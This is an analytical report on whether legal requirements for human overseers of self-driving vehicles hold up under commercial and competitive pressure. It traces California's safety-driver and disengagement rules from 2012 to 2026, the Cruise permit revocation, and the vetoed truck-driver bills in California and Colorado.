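# Do legal human-in-the-loop requirements for AI survive commercial and competitive pressure? The record of self-driving vehicles

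## What the law can require of a human overseer, and how such a rule can weaken

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal duty to keep a person in a position to watch an automated system, approve its actions or step in when it fails. This report calls all such duties oversight mandates. Self-driving vehicles came under them earlier than most other uses of AI. In 2012, California's legislature allowed self-driving vehicles on public roads for testing, with a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for those test drivers in 2014 and made it possible to operate vehicles with nobody at the wheel in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Worldwide, some mandates disappeared within a few years, others survived heavy lobbying,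 and legislatures were still passing new ones in 2026.

The record of self-driving vehicles bears on whether a duty to keep a human in charge of any AI system can last once companies stand to gain from ending that duty. Some terms need defining first, because "a human in the loop" can mean a trained driver within reach of the wheel or a support worker in another country.

### Levels of automation

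The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a vehicle that drives itself everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time. The human must still supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety requires it, according to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A Level 3 feature drives by itself in limited conditions but may require the human to take over. A Level 4 feature never requires this. If it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. The hardware and software behind Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system (ADS).

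A level describes what the maker designed a feature to do, not how well the feature does it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulations finalised in April 2026, covers vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of Level 3, 4 or 5 operation, and a person monitoring from inside does not change a test vehicle's classification. The law can therefore require a driver in a Level 4 prototype even though the design does not call for one. A Level 2 driver does the part of the driving that the feature was not designed to do, while a Level 4 prototype has a driver because nobody has yet shown that the design works. Good enough evidence could make the prototype's driver unnecessary.

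### The human roles, from the driver's seat outward

A human-presence rule requires a qualified person inside the vehicle, such as a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over when needed. California requires the safety driver to hold the right licence for the vehicle and to be capable of taking physical control at any time. The company must provide training, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also certify that the driver has held a licence for three years, has no more than one violation point, has not been at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone, and has not been convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years.

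A safety monitor also rides on board and can stop the vehicle, but may sit somewhere other than the driver's seat. InsideEVs (2026) reported that when Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its monitors sat in the front passenger seat, while its service in the San Francisco Bay Area had safety drivers behind the wheel. A monitor without a steering wheel can do little except stop the vehicle, which is the right response to many failures but the wrong one on a railway crossing.

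A remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time from outside the vehicle, steering and braking over a wireless link. A remote assistant gives the ADS information or advice but does not steer or brake. The terms are not fully settled. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, found that one document uses "remote management" as a heading that includes remote driving, while another uses it for everything except driving. They also note that SAE's definition lets a "remote" driver sit inside the vehicle, away from the driver's seat and the built-in controls. A law that merely requires a "remote operator" therefore leaves largely open what that person must do.

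A remote assistant differs from a safety driver in role as well as location. SAE defines remote assistance as event-driven, meaning that help arrives when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. *Advice, not control* (2026), a statement by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, describes staff who answer the vehicle's requests, do not continuously monitor it, and give advice that the ADS may reject. Such staff can help with difficulties that the ADS recognises, but an error it does not detect produces no request, and catching such errors is much of a safety driver's job.

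California narrows this gap a little by requiring that remote assistants be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop, not just give advice. They need a driver's licence and company training, but not the three-year licence history, clean record and state permit required of a remote driver. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence is sufficient, according to the California State Assembly briefing.

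A staffed telephone line places the human overseer furthest from the controls. Since July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a California permit to test light vehicles without a driver have had to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Someone at the roadside must first notice the problem and call. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, before the 30-second limit applied, Waymo kept one dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

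### How a requirement ends or shrinks

Lawmakers seldom repeal an oversight mandate outright. The commoner routes are these:

- The requirement lapses on schedule. Under a staged permit, a company first tests with a safety driver and may drop the driver after meeting set conditions. California asks for 50,000 miles of automated driving with a driver on board, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, of which up to 400,000 may come from elsewhere. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use.
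- An authority grants an exemption, so that a named company or class of vehicles need not follow a rule that stays in force for everyone else. American federal vehicle standards allow for this, and California accepts a federally exempted vehicle if the company explains how it departs from the standards.
- A governor or president vetoes the requirement before it takes effect. A vetoed bill never reaches the statute book, so a count of enacted laws will miss it.
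- A higher level of government overrides the rule, which lawyers call preemption. A state can do this to a city, and the federal government to a state.
- Regulators dilute the requirement, keeping a human but in a weaker role.

Beijing diluted its requirement for a human overseer in stages in 2022, without removing the human. According to China Services Info's *Beijing grants autonomous driving permits to robotaxis*, permits in April let two companies, Baidu and Pony.ai, move the safety operator from behind the wheel to the front passenger seat, and later permits allowed a move to the back seat. The Ministry of Transport's national *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) then let fully autonomous taxis replace the person on board with remote safety officers, provided that the city government approved and there was at least one officer for every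 three vehicles.

Regulators can also reinstate a requirement for a human driver. After a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, the DMV revoked the company's permit, and when it restored permission in late 2022, it required a safety driver. The 2026 regulations give the DMV a standing power to order a test driver or support staff back into a company's vehicles under certain conditions.

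### Four tests of survival

Whether an oversight mandate has survived is really four questions, and California shows how far apart the answers can lie.

California's regulations still require a test driver in a test vehicle, "except as provided in Section 227.42", which covers the driverless permit.

The driver requirement looks stronger when measured by company than by distance. In June 2026, thirty-six companies held permits to test with a driver, and only six had ever received one to test without a driver. But of the roughly 9 million test miles driven in the year to November 2025, about 4.2 million were driverless, and these figures exclude Waymo's commercial service.

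A jurisdiction can keep the word "supervision" in its rule while reducing what the human must be able to do, from taking the wheel at once to answering a query. In most cases, how much the rule demands depends on how fast the person must be able to act and whether the person or the machine decides that action is needed.

According to a California State Assembly briefing, the DMV has taken enforcement action against only two manufacturers since testing began, Pony.ai and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Until 2026 the department's only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit, and it was reluctant to do either. Police may now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty.

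Tesla began offering some Austin rides without safety monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Texas had not required anyone on board, so removing the monitors is evidence about Tesla's plans, not about whether a legal requirement would last.

### What the human costs

The commercial case against a human-presence rule rests mostly on wages. Transdev's *L2* advertisement, for an operator of self-driving cars in Phoenix, Arizona, offers $23 to $26, evidently per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages at 70.0 percent of what private American employers spend on labour, with benefits making up the rest. Dividing the midpoint of the advertised range, $24.50, by 0.70 gives a labour cost of $35.00 per person per hour. The cost per vehicle-hour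 is $35.00 divided by the number of vehicles each person looks after. The last column below assumes each vehicle is in service for 5,000 hours a year, or a little under 14 hours a day.

| Staffing | Labour cost per vehicle-hour | Labour cost per vehicle-year |
|---|---|---|
| One person per vehicle | $35.00 | $175,000 |
| One person per five vehicles | $7.00 | $35,000 |
| One person per forty vehicles | $0.88 | $4,375 |

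Other wage assumptions change the amounts but not the proportions. The median taxi driver earned $42,100 in May 2025 and the median heavy-truck driver $58,640, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*. Those salaries come to about $29 and $40 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year, with the same allowance for benefits. The bottom row is close to current practice, since Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines, so the row probably overstates Waymo's cost. However, the calculation leaves out breaks, supervisors, workstations and network links, which would raise the cost.

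Cutting staff from one person per vehicle to one per five saves $28.00 an hour per vehicle, while cutting further to one per forty saves only about $6 more. A company therefore has a strong reason to fight a rule that requires a person in every vehicle, but much less reason to fight one that sets a modest staffing ratio for a remote centre.

Moving the person out of the vehicle saves little money by itself. One remote operator per vehicle saves money over a driver on board only through cheaper outsourced labour, according to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which also found that no jurisdiction then required that ratio. Remote driving occupies a person for as long as a vehicle needs driving, but drivers can still be shared among vehicles. Madadi (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*,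 simulated Dutch road freight and found that six remote drivers could handle ten trucks without delay, a 40 percent saving in labour, and that four could do so with small delays.

Remote assistance can involve far fewer operators per vehicle. The 2024 paper cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. That interval is based on how often Waymo's test vehicles disengaged in California in 2018. Disengagements are an imperfect stand-in for requests for help, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

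### Commercial and competitive pressure

Commercial pressure consists of the roughly $34 an hour difference between the top and bottom rows of the table, together with the lobbying that a company will pay for to obtain it. This pressure would exist even if the world had only one robotaxi company and one legislature.

Competitive pressure comes from rival operators and rival governments. An operator that still pays safety drivers will struggle to match the fares of one that does not. States worry about losing investment to a neighbour with lighter rules. Twenty-six American states allowed full deployment of automated vehicles by April 2026, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026). Countries and their leading cities compete in the same way. Beijing designed its latest regulations to speed up deployment and encourage continued investment,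 according to Hope's *Beijing Introduces New Rules as China Pushes Self-Driving Tech* (2025).

Commercial and competitive pressure usually push in the same direction, but they need not. A company that already holds a driverless permit has secured its labour savings, and may be content to see its competitors face a 500,000-mile threshold. Commercial pressure shows up in lobbying and in testimony about cost, while competitive pressure shows up when officials point to other places and when rules change soon after a neighbour's.

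A safety driver may be removed because the vehicle has become safe enough to operate without one, rather than because of commercial or competitive pressure. A requirement that lapses under a staged permit fits either explanation, since whoever set the permit's conditions may have been under pressure. Cases are more informative when a rule loosened although the safety evidence had not improved, or stayed in place while the evidence improved.

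## California's robotaxis: a safety driver required, then made optional

Before 2012, California law did not require vehicles to have a human driver, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012) of 28 August. Senate Bill 1298 (SB 1298) introduced that requirement and made self-driving cars explicitly legal. Google, then the leading developer, supported the bill, as did a motoring club, a disability organisation and two technology trade groups. The committee listed no opponents. Senator Alex Padilla, who wrote the bill, argued that it would save lives and create jobs, and noted that Nevada already had a similar law and four other states were considering one. Governor Jerry Brown signed it at Google's headquarters, Automotive Fleet (2012) reported.

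California's *SB 1298* (2012) required a licensed safety driver in test cars and DMV approval for any use beyond such testing. It required the DMV to write safety rules for vehicles "with or without the presence of a driver inside" and to hold public hearings before adopting any driverless rule. When a company applied to run driverless cars, the DMV could require a driver if it found one necessary for safety.

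California's first testing rules took effect in September 2014. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted them in full. A company had to carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, name and train its drivers, and test the vehicle first under controlled conditions resembling the roads it would use. Because the company itself then decided whether the vehicle was safe enough for public roads, the driver was the main safeguard.

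### From the 2015 draft to the 2018 rules

In December 2015, the California DMV proposed extending the driver requirement from test cars to cars in public use. Its draft rules, outlined in *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015), would have required a licensed driver with a special certificate to monitor the car at all times and be responsible for its traffic violations. The draft excluded driverless cars because, the DMV said, manufacturers needed more experience testing them on public roads, although the DMV's own rules still required a driver in every test car.

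Google, which was building a prototype with no steering wheel or brake pedal, told Fortune (2015) that it was "gravely disappointed". Chris Urmson, who led its self-driving project, objected that the rule would exclude people who cannot drive, according to ITS International's *California self-driving car rules ‘perplexing’* (2015). Robohub's *California’s new DMV regulations may kill the state’s robocar lead* (2015) explained that Google's research had also convinced the company that handing control from software to a human was itself dangerous. That argument suited Google's business plan, but it has some merit, because an owner who almost never needs to intervene may be slow to do so when it matters.

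The DMV reversed its position within a year. California DMV's *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016) set out a path to driverless testing and deployment, and kept the licensed-driver requirement only for Level 3 vehicles, which may prompt a human to take over. In the meantime, the DMV had heard from manufacturers, consumer groups, disabled people and local agencies, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had published a policy on automated vehicles. Google's complaint was therefore only one of several influences.

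A formal proposal followed in March 2017. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), the department considered banning driverless tests but decided against it because the technology was advancing rapidly and the department wanted to see tests begin on vehicles that could offer people new mobility options. It cited no crash rate or other performance measure for this decision. A press report reposted by Consumer Watchdog as *Robot Cars — With No Human Driver — Could Hit California Roads Next Year* (2017) described the proposal as coming "after months of criticism" and putting California "back on the map".

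The proposal drew 86 written comments and 28 speakers at a hearing, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). Some commenters, mostly unnamed in the DMV's summary, called the reporting duties burdensome and said that coordinating tests with hundreds of local governments would cause delays. Others wanted cities to be able to refuse testing. The DMV replied that state law gave the decision to the department alone.

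The sharpest criticism concerned proof of safety. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit group, complained that the rules relied on nonexistent federal standards for autonomous technology. One commenter asked for at least a year of testing with a backup driver before any driverless test. The DMV called the period arbitrary, since one company might drive a few miles in a year and another hundreds of thousands. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobby group, objected that manufacturers would decide for themselves what "safe" meant. The DMV did not answer the substance of this objection, saying it did not concern text the agency had changed in that round.

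Several conditions in the early drafts did not survive into the 2018 rules, though some returned in another form in 2026:

| Condition | Drafts of 2015 and 2016 | Rules of 2018 | Rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check on the vehicle | Driving test by an independent organisation | None; the company certifies that the vehicle is safe | DMV review of a safety case |
| Role of local government | Ordinance or resolution before driverless testing | Written notice from the company | Power for emergency officials to clear vehicles from a zone |
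| Testing before driverless deployment | Driverless test permit and at least one annual report on human takeovers | Summary of testing, with no minimum mileage | 50,000 miles with a driver, then 50,000 without |

The DMV abandoned the independent driving test because it could not devise pass/fail criteria that every tester would apply in the same way. In October 2017, the Legislature also removed the 180-day wait that SB 1298 had required before an approval could take effect.

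From 2 April 2018, California no longer required a safety driver in every self-driving car, a change that *California Scraps Safety Driver Rules For Self-Driving Cars* (Wakabayashi, 2018) had reported that February. To test without a driver, a company now had to certify that its vehicle met the description of Level 4 or 5, and have a communication link to a trained remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police. To deploy the vehicle commercially, it had to certify that the vehicle would obey traffic law, summarise its testing and collisions, and state that it was satisfied the vehicle was safe.

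In March 2018, after the DMV had announced the change but before it took effect, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was watching a video. Supporters of requiring a safety driver could cite the software's failure, while opponents could cite the driver's failure to catch it. When Waymo received a California driverless permit later that year, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said that the DMV was "simply trusting Waymo". The rules did rely largely on companies' own certifications.

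### How Cruise lost its driverless permits

Few companies have used the permission to operate without a safety driver. By June 2026 the DMV had issued only a few permits for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly briefing. The number of companies with permits to test with a driver had fallen to 36 from a peak of 58. The briefing is inconsistent about how many companies still held a deployment permit, but it names only Waymo. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. By comparison, all companies' test driving totaled about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

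Cruise, owned by General Motors, was one of the companies that had a deployment permit and lost it. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, allowed Cruise to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV had no formal sanction milder than suspending a permit, so it negotiated, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

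On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's deployment and driverless test permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

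The DMV needed no new rule to do this. Since 2018, a company without a driverless permit has still had to put a driver in every test car, so withdrawing the permit brings the requirement back. Waymo, which had done nothing wrong in this case, carried on without drivers. This arrangement is probably easier to defend politically than a general ban, because companies have no reason to lobby against a sanction on a competitor.

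The case is weaker evidence that the regulator can supervise a fleet closely. The DMV depended on Cruise for its account of the crash, and the briefing links the loss of the permits to the alleged deception, so the crash alone might not have led the DMV to act. Cruise's passenger service never resumed, even with human drivers, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the business. If a driver costs about $35 an hour, a robotaxi company that must employ one in every car loses most of its reason to exist, so for Cruise the driver requirement worked more like a closure order than a safety measure.

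It is uncertain whether a driver would have prevented the injury, but a person on board might well have noticed the impact and kept the car where it was. The Pony.ai crash of 2021, after which the DMV also restored a driver requirement, left less time to react. Federal investigators found that the vehicle hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. An alert safety driver might have intervened in time, but a remote assistant waiting for a request would have had almost no chance.

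### The 2026 staged permit and the power to bring a driver back

The regulations of 28 April 2026 gave the DMV formal power to impose the kind of restrictions it had negotiated with Cruise, along with others. It may now cut a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require "an autonomous vehicle test driver or support personnel" in the vehicle under certain conditions. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. If the DMV had held this power in August 2023, it could have required drivers in Cruise's cars while leaving the company's permits in place.

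A milder sanction is easier to use, so the DMV is more likely to require a human again than when it could only revoke a permit or do nothing. But the requirement would be a temporary remedy for a particular fault. The words "or support personnel" also allow the DMV to accept someone other than a qualified test driver.

The same regulations lengthened the route to driverless operation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before commercial deployment. Heavy trucks, which the regulations newly allow, must complete ten times those distances. Previously, the state had set no minimum mileage and no fixed order of permits. In 2018 the DMV had rejected a requirement for a year of supervised testing because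 the length of testing indicates little about the distance driven, an objection that a mileage minimum meets.

The mileage requirement is nevertheless modest. Waymo averaged about 61,000 miles a day in California from 2023 to September 2025, so its fleet would have covered 50,000 miles in less than a day. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, a newcomer would need 2,500 hours of driving. Safety drivers' labour would cost $87,500 at $35 an hour, a small sum for a robotaxi developer. And 50,000 miles is far too few to measure how often a vehicle kills or seriously injures someone.

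The safety case probably matters more. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will assess its substance, with outside technical help if necessary. The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulations do not define. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that companies must describe how their evidence supports the safety case but need not submit all of it. The DMV can therefore examine a company's reasoning more closely than it could in 2018, but the company still chooses much of what the DMV sees.

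### The end of disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a vehicle leaves automated mode because the technology fails or the test driver must take over for safety. Starting with its 2014 rules, California required companies testing self-driving vehicles there to report disengagements every year. These reports were the main public record of what safety drivers did.

Companies disliked the reports. In the 2017 consultation, commenters called them burdensome and blamed them for misleading press coverage, and General Motors argued that they offered little insight into safety. The DMV defended them at the time, saying they helped it understand the technology's limits and check whether companies were fixing problems. In 2026 it abolished them, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

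Four kinds of data took their place:

- System failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilisations, when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and needs a human, on the spot or remote, to drive it or retrieve it.
- Hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles an hour, if the vehicle slows by 3 metres per second or more and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
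- Total miles travelled.

The DMV had good reason to be dissatisfied with the old measure, because a cautious company whose drivers took over early could look worse than a reckless one, and drivers also intervened for routine reasons. The 2018 rules also did not require companies to send the DMV crash or disengagement reports for commercially deployed vehicles. Companies must now report crashes, immobilisations, system failures and mileage for those vehicles too.

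However, the reports now contain less about safety drivers' judgement. Suppose a safety driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, although nothing has malfunctioned. The old rules required the company to report that takeover if it was necessary for safety. Under the new rules, the company may classify it as a precaution and not report it. Yet such takeovers are among the best evidence of whether a car still needs a driver. According to the DMV, "stakeholders" pressed for companies to report system failures instead of disengagements, to avoid reports of routine takeovers.

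### Was the requirement completed or eroded?

SB 1298 is strong evidence that California always meant the safety driver to be temporary. The statute defined an "operator" to include someone who starts the system with nobody in the driver's seat, and it set out how a company could apply to run a driverless car. When the DMV ended the universal safety driver requirement in 2018, it used a power the Legislature had given it six years earlier. Google had supported the bill even though it included the driver requirement, presumably knowing that it also provided a way to lift that requirement.

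But the statute did not oblige the DMV to drop the safety-driver requirement in 2018, or on those terms. In December 2015 the department intended to keep a driver in every deployed car. It then changed course under criticism and weakened its draft conditions before any company had to meet them. If the safety driver was meant to be a temporary stage, nobody had set the standard for ending it. California did not require a minimum driving distance or a safety case until 2026, long after Waymo had removed its drivers. Commercial and competitive pressure therefore explains the timing and lenient terms of the 2018 change better than it explains why the requirement ended.

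An earlier version of SB 1298 was much stricter. It required a licensed driver in the seat until the vehicle met NHTSA's requirements for operating without one, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (17 May 2012). The Assembly's amendments let the DMV set those requirements instead. When the DMV proposed its driverless rules in 2017, NHTSA still had no regulations on testing or operating automated vehicles. Under the earlier wording, Waymo would have had to keep a driver in every car until NHTSA set its requirements.

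## Heavy trucks in California and Colorado: bills to keep a human in the cab

California's 2018 rules let robotaxis run without a driver but kept self-driving trucks off the road altogether. For about a decade, the DMV refused to license any self-driving vehicle rated at 10,001 pounds or more when loaded, a class that runs from large delivery vans to 80,000-pound articulated trucks. A safety driver in the cab made no difference, because the ban covered every kind of test. Many Californian companies therefore tested their trucks in states such as Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

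The ban was stricter than a human-presence rule, but the DMV could lift it without a vote by the Legislature. The Teamsters, a union whose California branch represents more than 250,000 people, backed a law that would require a human in the cab even if the DMV opened the roads to automated trucks.

### Three bills in California

Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), introduced by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have required a human driver in any truck over 10,000 pounds with Level 3, 4 or 5 automation. The DMV would have had to report to the Legislature on safety and employment by January 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever came later. The Assembly passed the bill 69–4 in May 2023 and the Senate passed it 36–2 in September, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*.

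The Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety advocates backed it. Driverless technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and chambers of commerce opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*. Some supporters backed the bill because they distrusted the regulator, the DMV. Laura Friedman, who chaired the Assembly's transportation committee, said the DMV "has not done a great job of regulating this space", and San Francisco's fire chief had complained about robotaxis obstructing emergency crews.

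Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 on 22 September 2023. He wrote that the bill was unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority to regulate automated trucks, consulted the highway patrol and NHTSA, and could suspend or revoke permits. Newsom had appointed the DMV's director, so he was also defending his own administration's control over automated trucks. Ten days later, a Cruise car was involved in a crash, after which the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits.

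Aguiar-Curry tried again in 2024 with AB 2286, and Newsom vetoed that too. In his message, reprinted in CARB's *2024* (2024), the state air regulator's page on the bill, he wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. He cited no crash figures for automated trucks. He had based his first veto on the DMV's competence, and his decision to base the second partly on what other states allowed is a sign of competitive pressure. Newsom added that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which the bill's supporters had not accepted.

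As reassurance, Newsom pointed to draft DMV rules that would have confined heavy automated trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles an hour. The DMV later relaxed that condition, and its final rules exclude the trucks only from local roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, unless they are on a direct route between depots, shippers, fuel stations and similar sites.

AB 33, the third bill, covered deliveries rather than heavy trucks. It would have barred self-driving vehicles with no human operator from delivering goods directly to homes or businesses, with a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *AB 33* (2025). The Assembly passed it 57–7 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it. The full Senate did not vote on it because Senator Gonzalez had the bill moved to the inactive file on 9 September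 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025). It was still there in June 2026. Gonzalez had supported the bill in committee, which suggests that its backers were holding it back, perhaps because they expected a third veto.

### The truck rules of April 2026

The California DMV lifted the ban on heavy self-driving trucks on 28 April 2026, in the same package that tightened the rules for robotaxis. Trucks go through the same permit stages as robotaxis, but need 500,000 test miles at each stage, at least 100,000 of them in California. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the DMV still excludes trucks carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household goods, as well as most heavy passenger vehicles.

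The first permits followed in August. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, received the first one, according to *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (Herger, 2026). *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) also names Kodiak's competitor Aurora among the first recipients.

Since testing must begin with a safety driver, the first trucks to use these permits will have a human in the cab, as AB 316 would have required. The DMV's rules differ from AB 316 in how long the human must stay and who decides. Under AB 316, the DMV's report to the Legislature would have been due around August 2031, five years after the first permits. Under the DMV's rules, ten trucks averaging 50 miles an hour for ten hours a day would cover 500,000 miles in 100 days. If a company counts 400,000 miles driven outside California,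 the remaining 100,000 would take 20 days. At $40 an hour, drivers for all 500,000 miles would cost about $400,000. The DMV must also accept the company's safety case, which may well take longer than the driving.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued in Alameda County on 5 August 2026, challenging the DMV and other state agencies mainly on procedural grounds. A California agency must prepare a detailed economic study, called a standardised regulatory impact assessment, for any "major" regulation, meaning one with at least $50 million in costs or benefits in its first year. The DMV estimated that its rules would cost $5.8 million and did not prepare the study. The union estimates first-year costs of almost $288 million, or almost $576 million including indirect costs, according to Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

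The union's estimate counts what self-driving truck companies would spend on entering California, including buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians. Its legal case therefore depends on the industry arriving quickly and hiring people, while its political case is that the industry will eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs. Both could be true, since a company can hire test drivers first and do without drivers later. The estimate may be too high. Ariel Wolf, who leads the autonomous vehicle practice at the law firm Venable, told FreightWaves that he did not expect a rush into California. But the regulation would still count as "major" if companies spent only about a sixth of the union's direct-cost figure.

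The union also objects to how the DMV made the decision. After the rules came out, union leaders said the Legislature should decide such a sweeping change and accused the DMV of acting "behind closed doors", according to Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026). The charge of secrecy is weak, because the DMV published a draft in August 2024, held a workshop and a public hearing, and twice reopened the text for comment before adopting it 20 months later.

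The complaint about the missing study is stronger. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), a free-market think tank's commentary criticizing the lawsuit, concedes that the procedural point "may have merit". The union asked the court to set the rules aside and to declare them major, which would require the DMV to do the study, so the commentary's objection that the union wants repeal instead of the study is wrong. The DMV and the Department of Finance declined to comment on the suit.

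If the union won, the old ban would presumably return, at least until the DMV completed the study and adopted the rules again. Testing a self-driving truck would then be illegal even with a safety driver, which is stricter than AB 316 or AB 2286 would have been.

### Colorado's two vetoes

Colorado started from the opposite default. Its 2017 law allows anyone to use an automated driving system that can comply with all applicable state and federal laws, so no human has to be on board. The law also set up a state task force that evaluates the technology's safety.

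In 2025, Colorado's legislature passed HB25-1122, which would have required a licensed commercial driver in any large commercial vehicle driven by an automated driving system. The driver would have had to monitor the vehicle, intervene to prevent illegal or unsafe driving, and sit in the driver's seat if the load was hazardous. Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence. The House passed the bill 55–9 and the Senate 27–8 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle*, 2025). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 29 May.

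Polis objected that no other state had such a mandate and that the bill would create a "first-in-the-nation prohibition" on testing and operating autonomous commercial vehicles, according to Truck Driver News. But California was stricter at the time, since it did not allow automated trucks even with a driver. Polis also argued that the 2017 law already provided a way to review the technology.

The sponsors tried again in 2026 with House Bill 26-1286 (HB26-1286), which passed the House 59–4 and the Senate 27–8. The bill history in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) shows that Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026, so it did not become law. The summary on the same page misleadingly calls the bill an "act" and describes it "as enacted".

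The 2026 bill kept the previous year's main duty and fines, but its sponsors made it temporary. The requirement would have expired on 1 September 2031, and the head of the state patrol would have had to report by November 2030 on its effects and on whether to continue it. The bill also added an exemption for truck-mounted attenuators, the heavy trucks with crash cushions that shield road crews. The final text, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286*, would have covered vehicles rated at 26,001 pounds or more.

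The number of representatives sponsoring the bill rose from 10 of 65 in 2025 to 43 in 2026, but Governor Jared Polis still vetoed it. He said the requirement would have kept Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation", as Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) reported. He had objected to a permanent rule in 2025 on much the same grounds. Making the rule expire after five years did not change his mind, presumably because five years is a long time to delay a new industry.

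### Would a human in the cab make trucks safer?

Both sides argue from safety. Peter Finn, co-chair of the union Teamsters California, said that the dangers of robotaxis grow "exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times heavier and travelling at highway speeds. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was more measured. He told legislators in *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (Moura, 2026) that heavy trucks take longer to stop and do more damage when they crash, and that a truck that stops in a highway lane can be very dangerous.

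The best safety argument for a human on board is the danger of a truck stopped on a motorway. A robotaxi on a city street can often reach a minimal risk condition by making a controlled stop, but a stationary truck on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. A driver in the cab could move the truck to the shoulder or set out the warning devices that federal rules require. Without a driver on board, the company may have to send someone.

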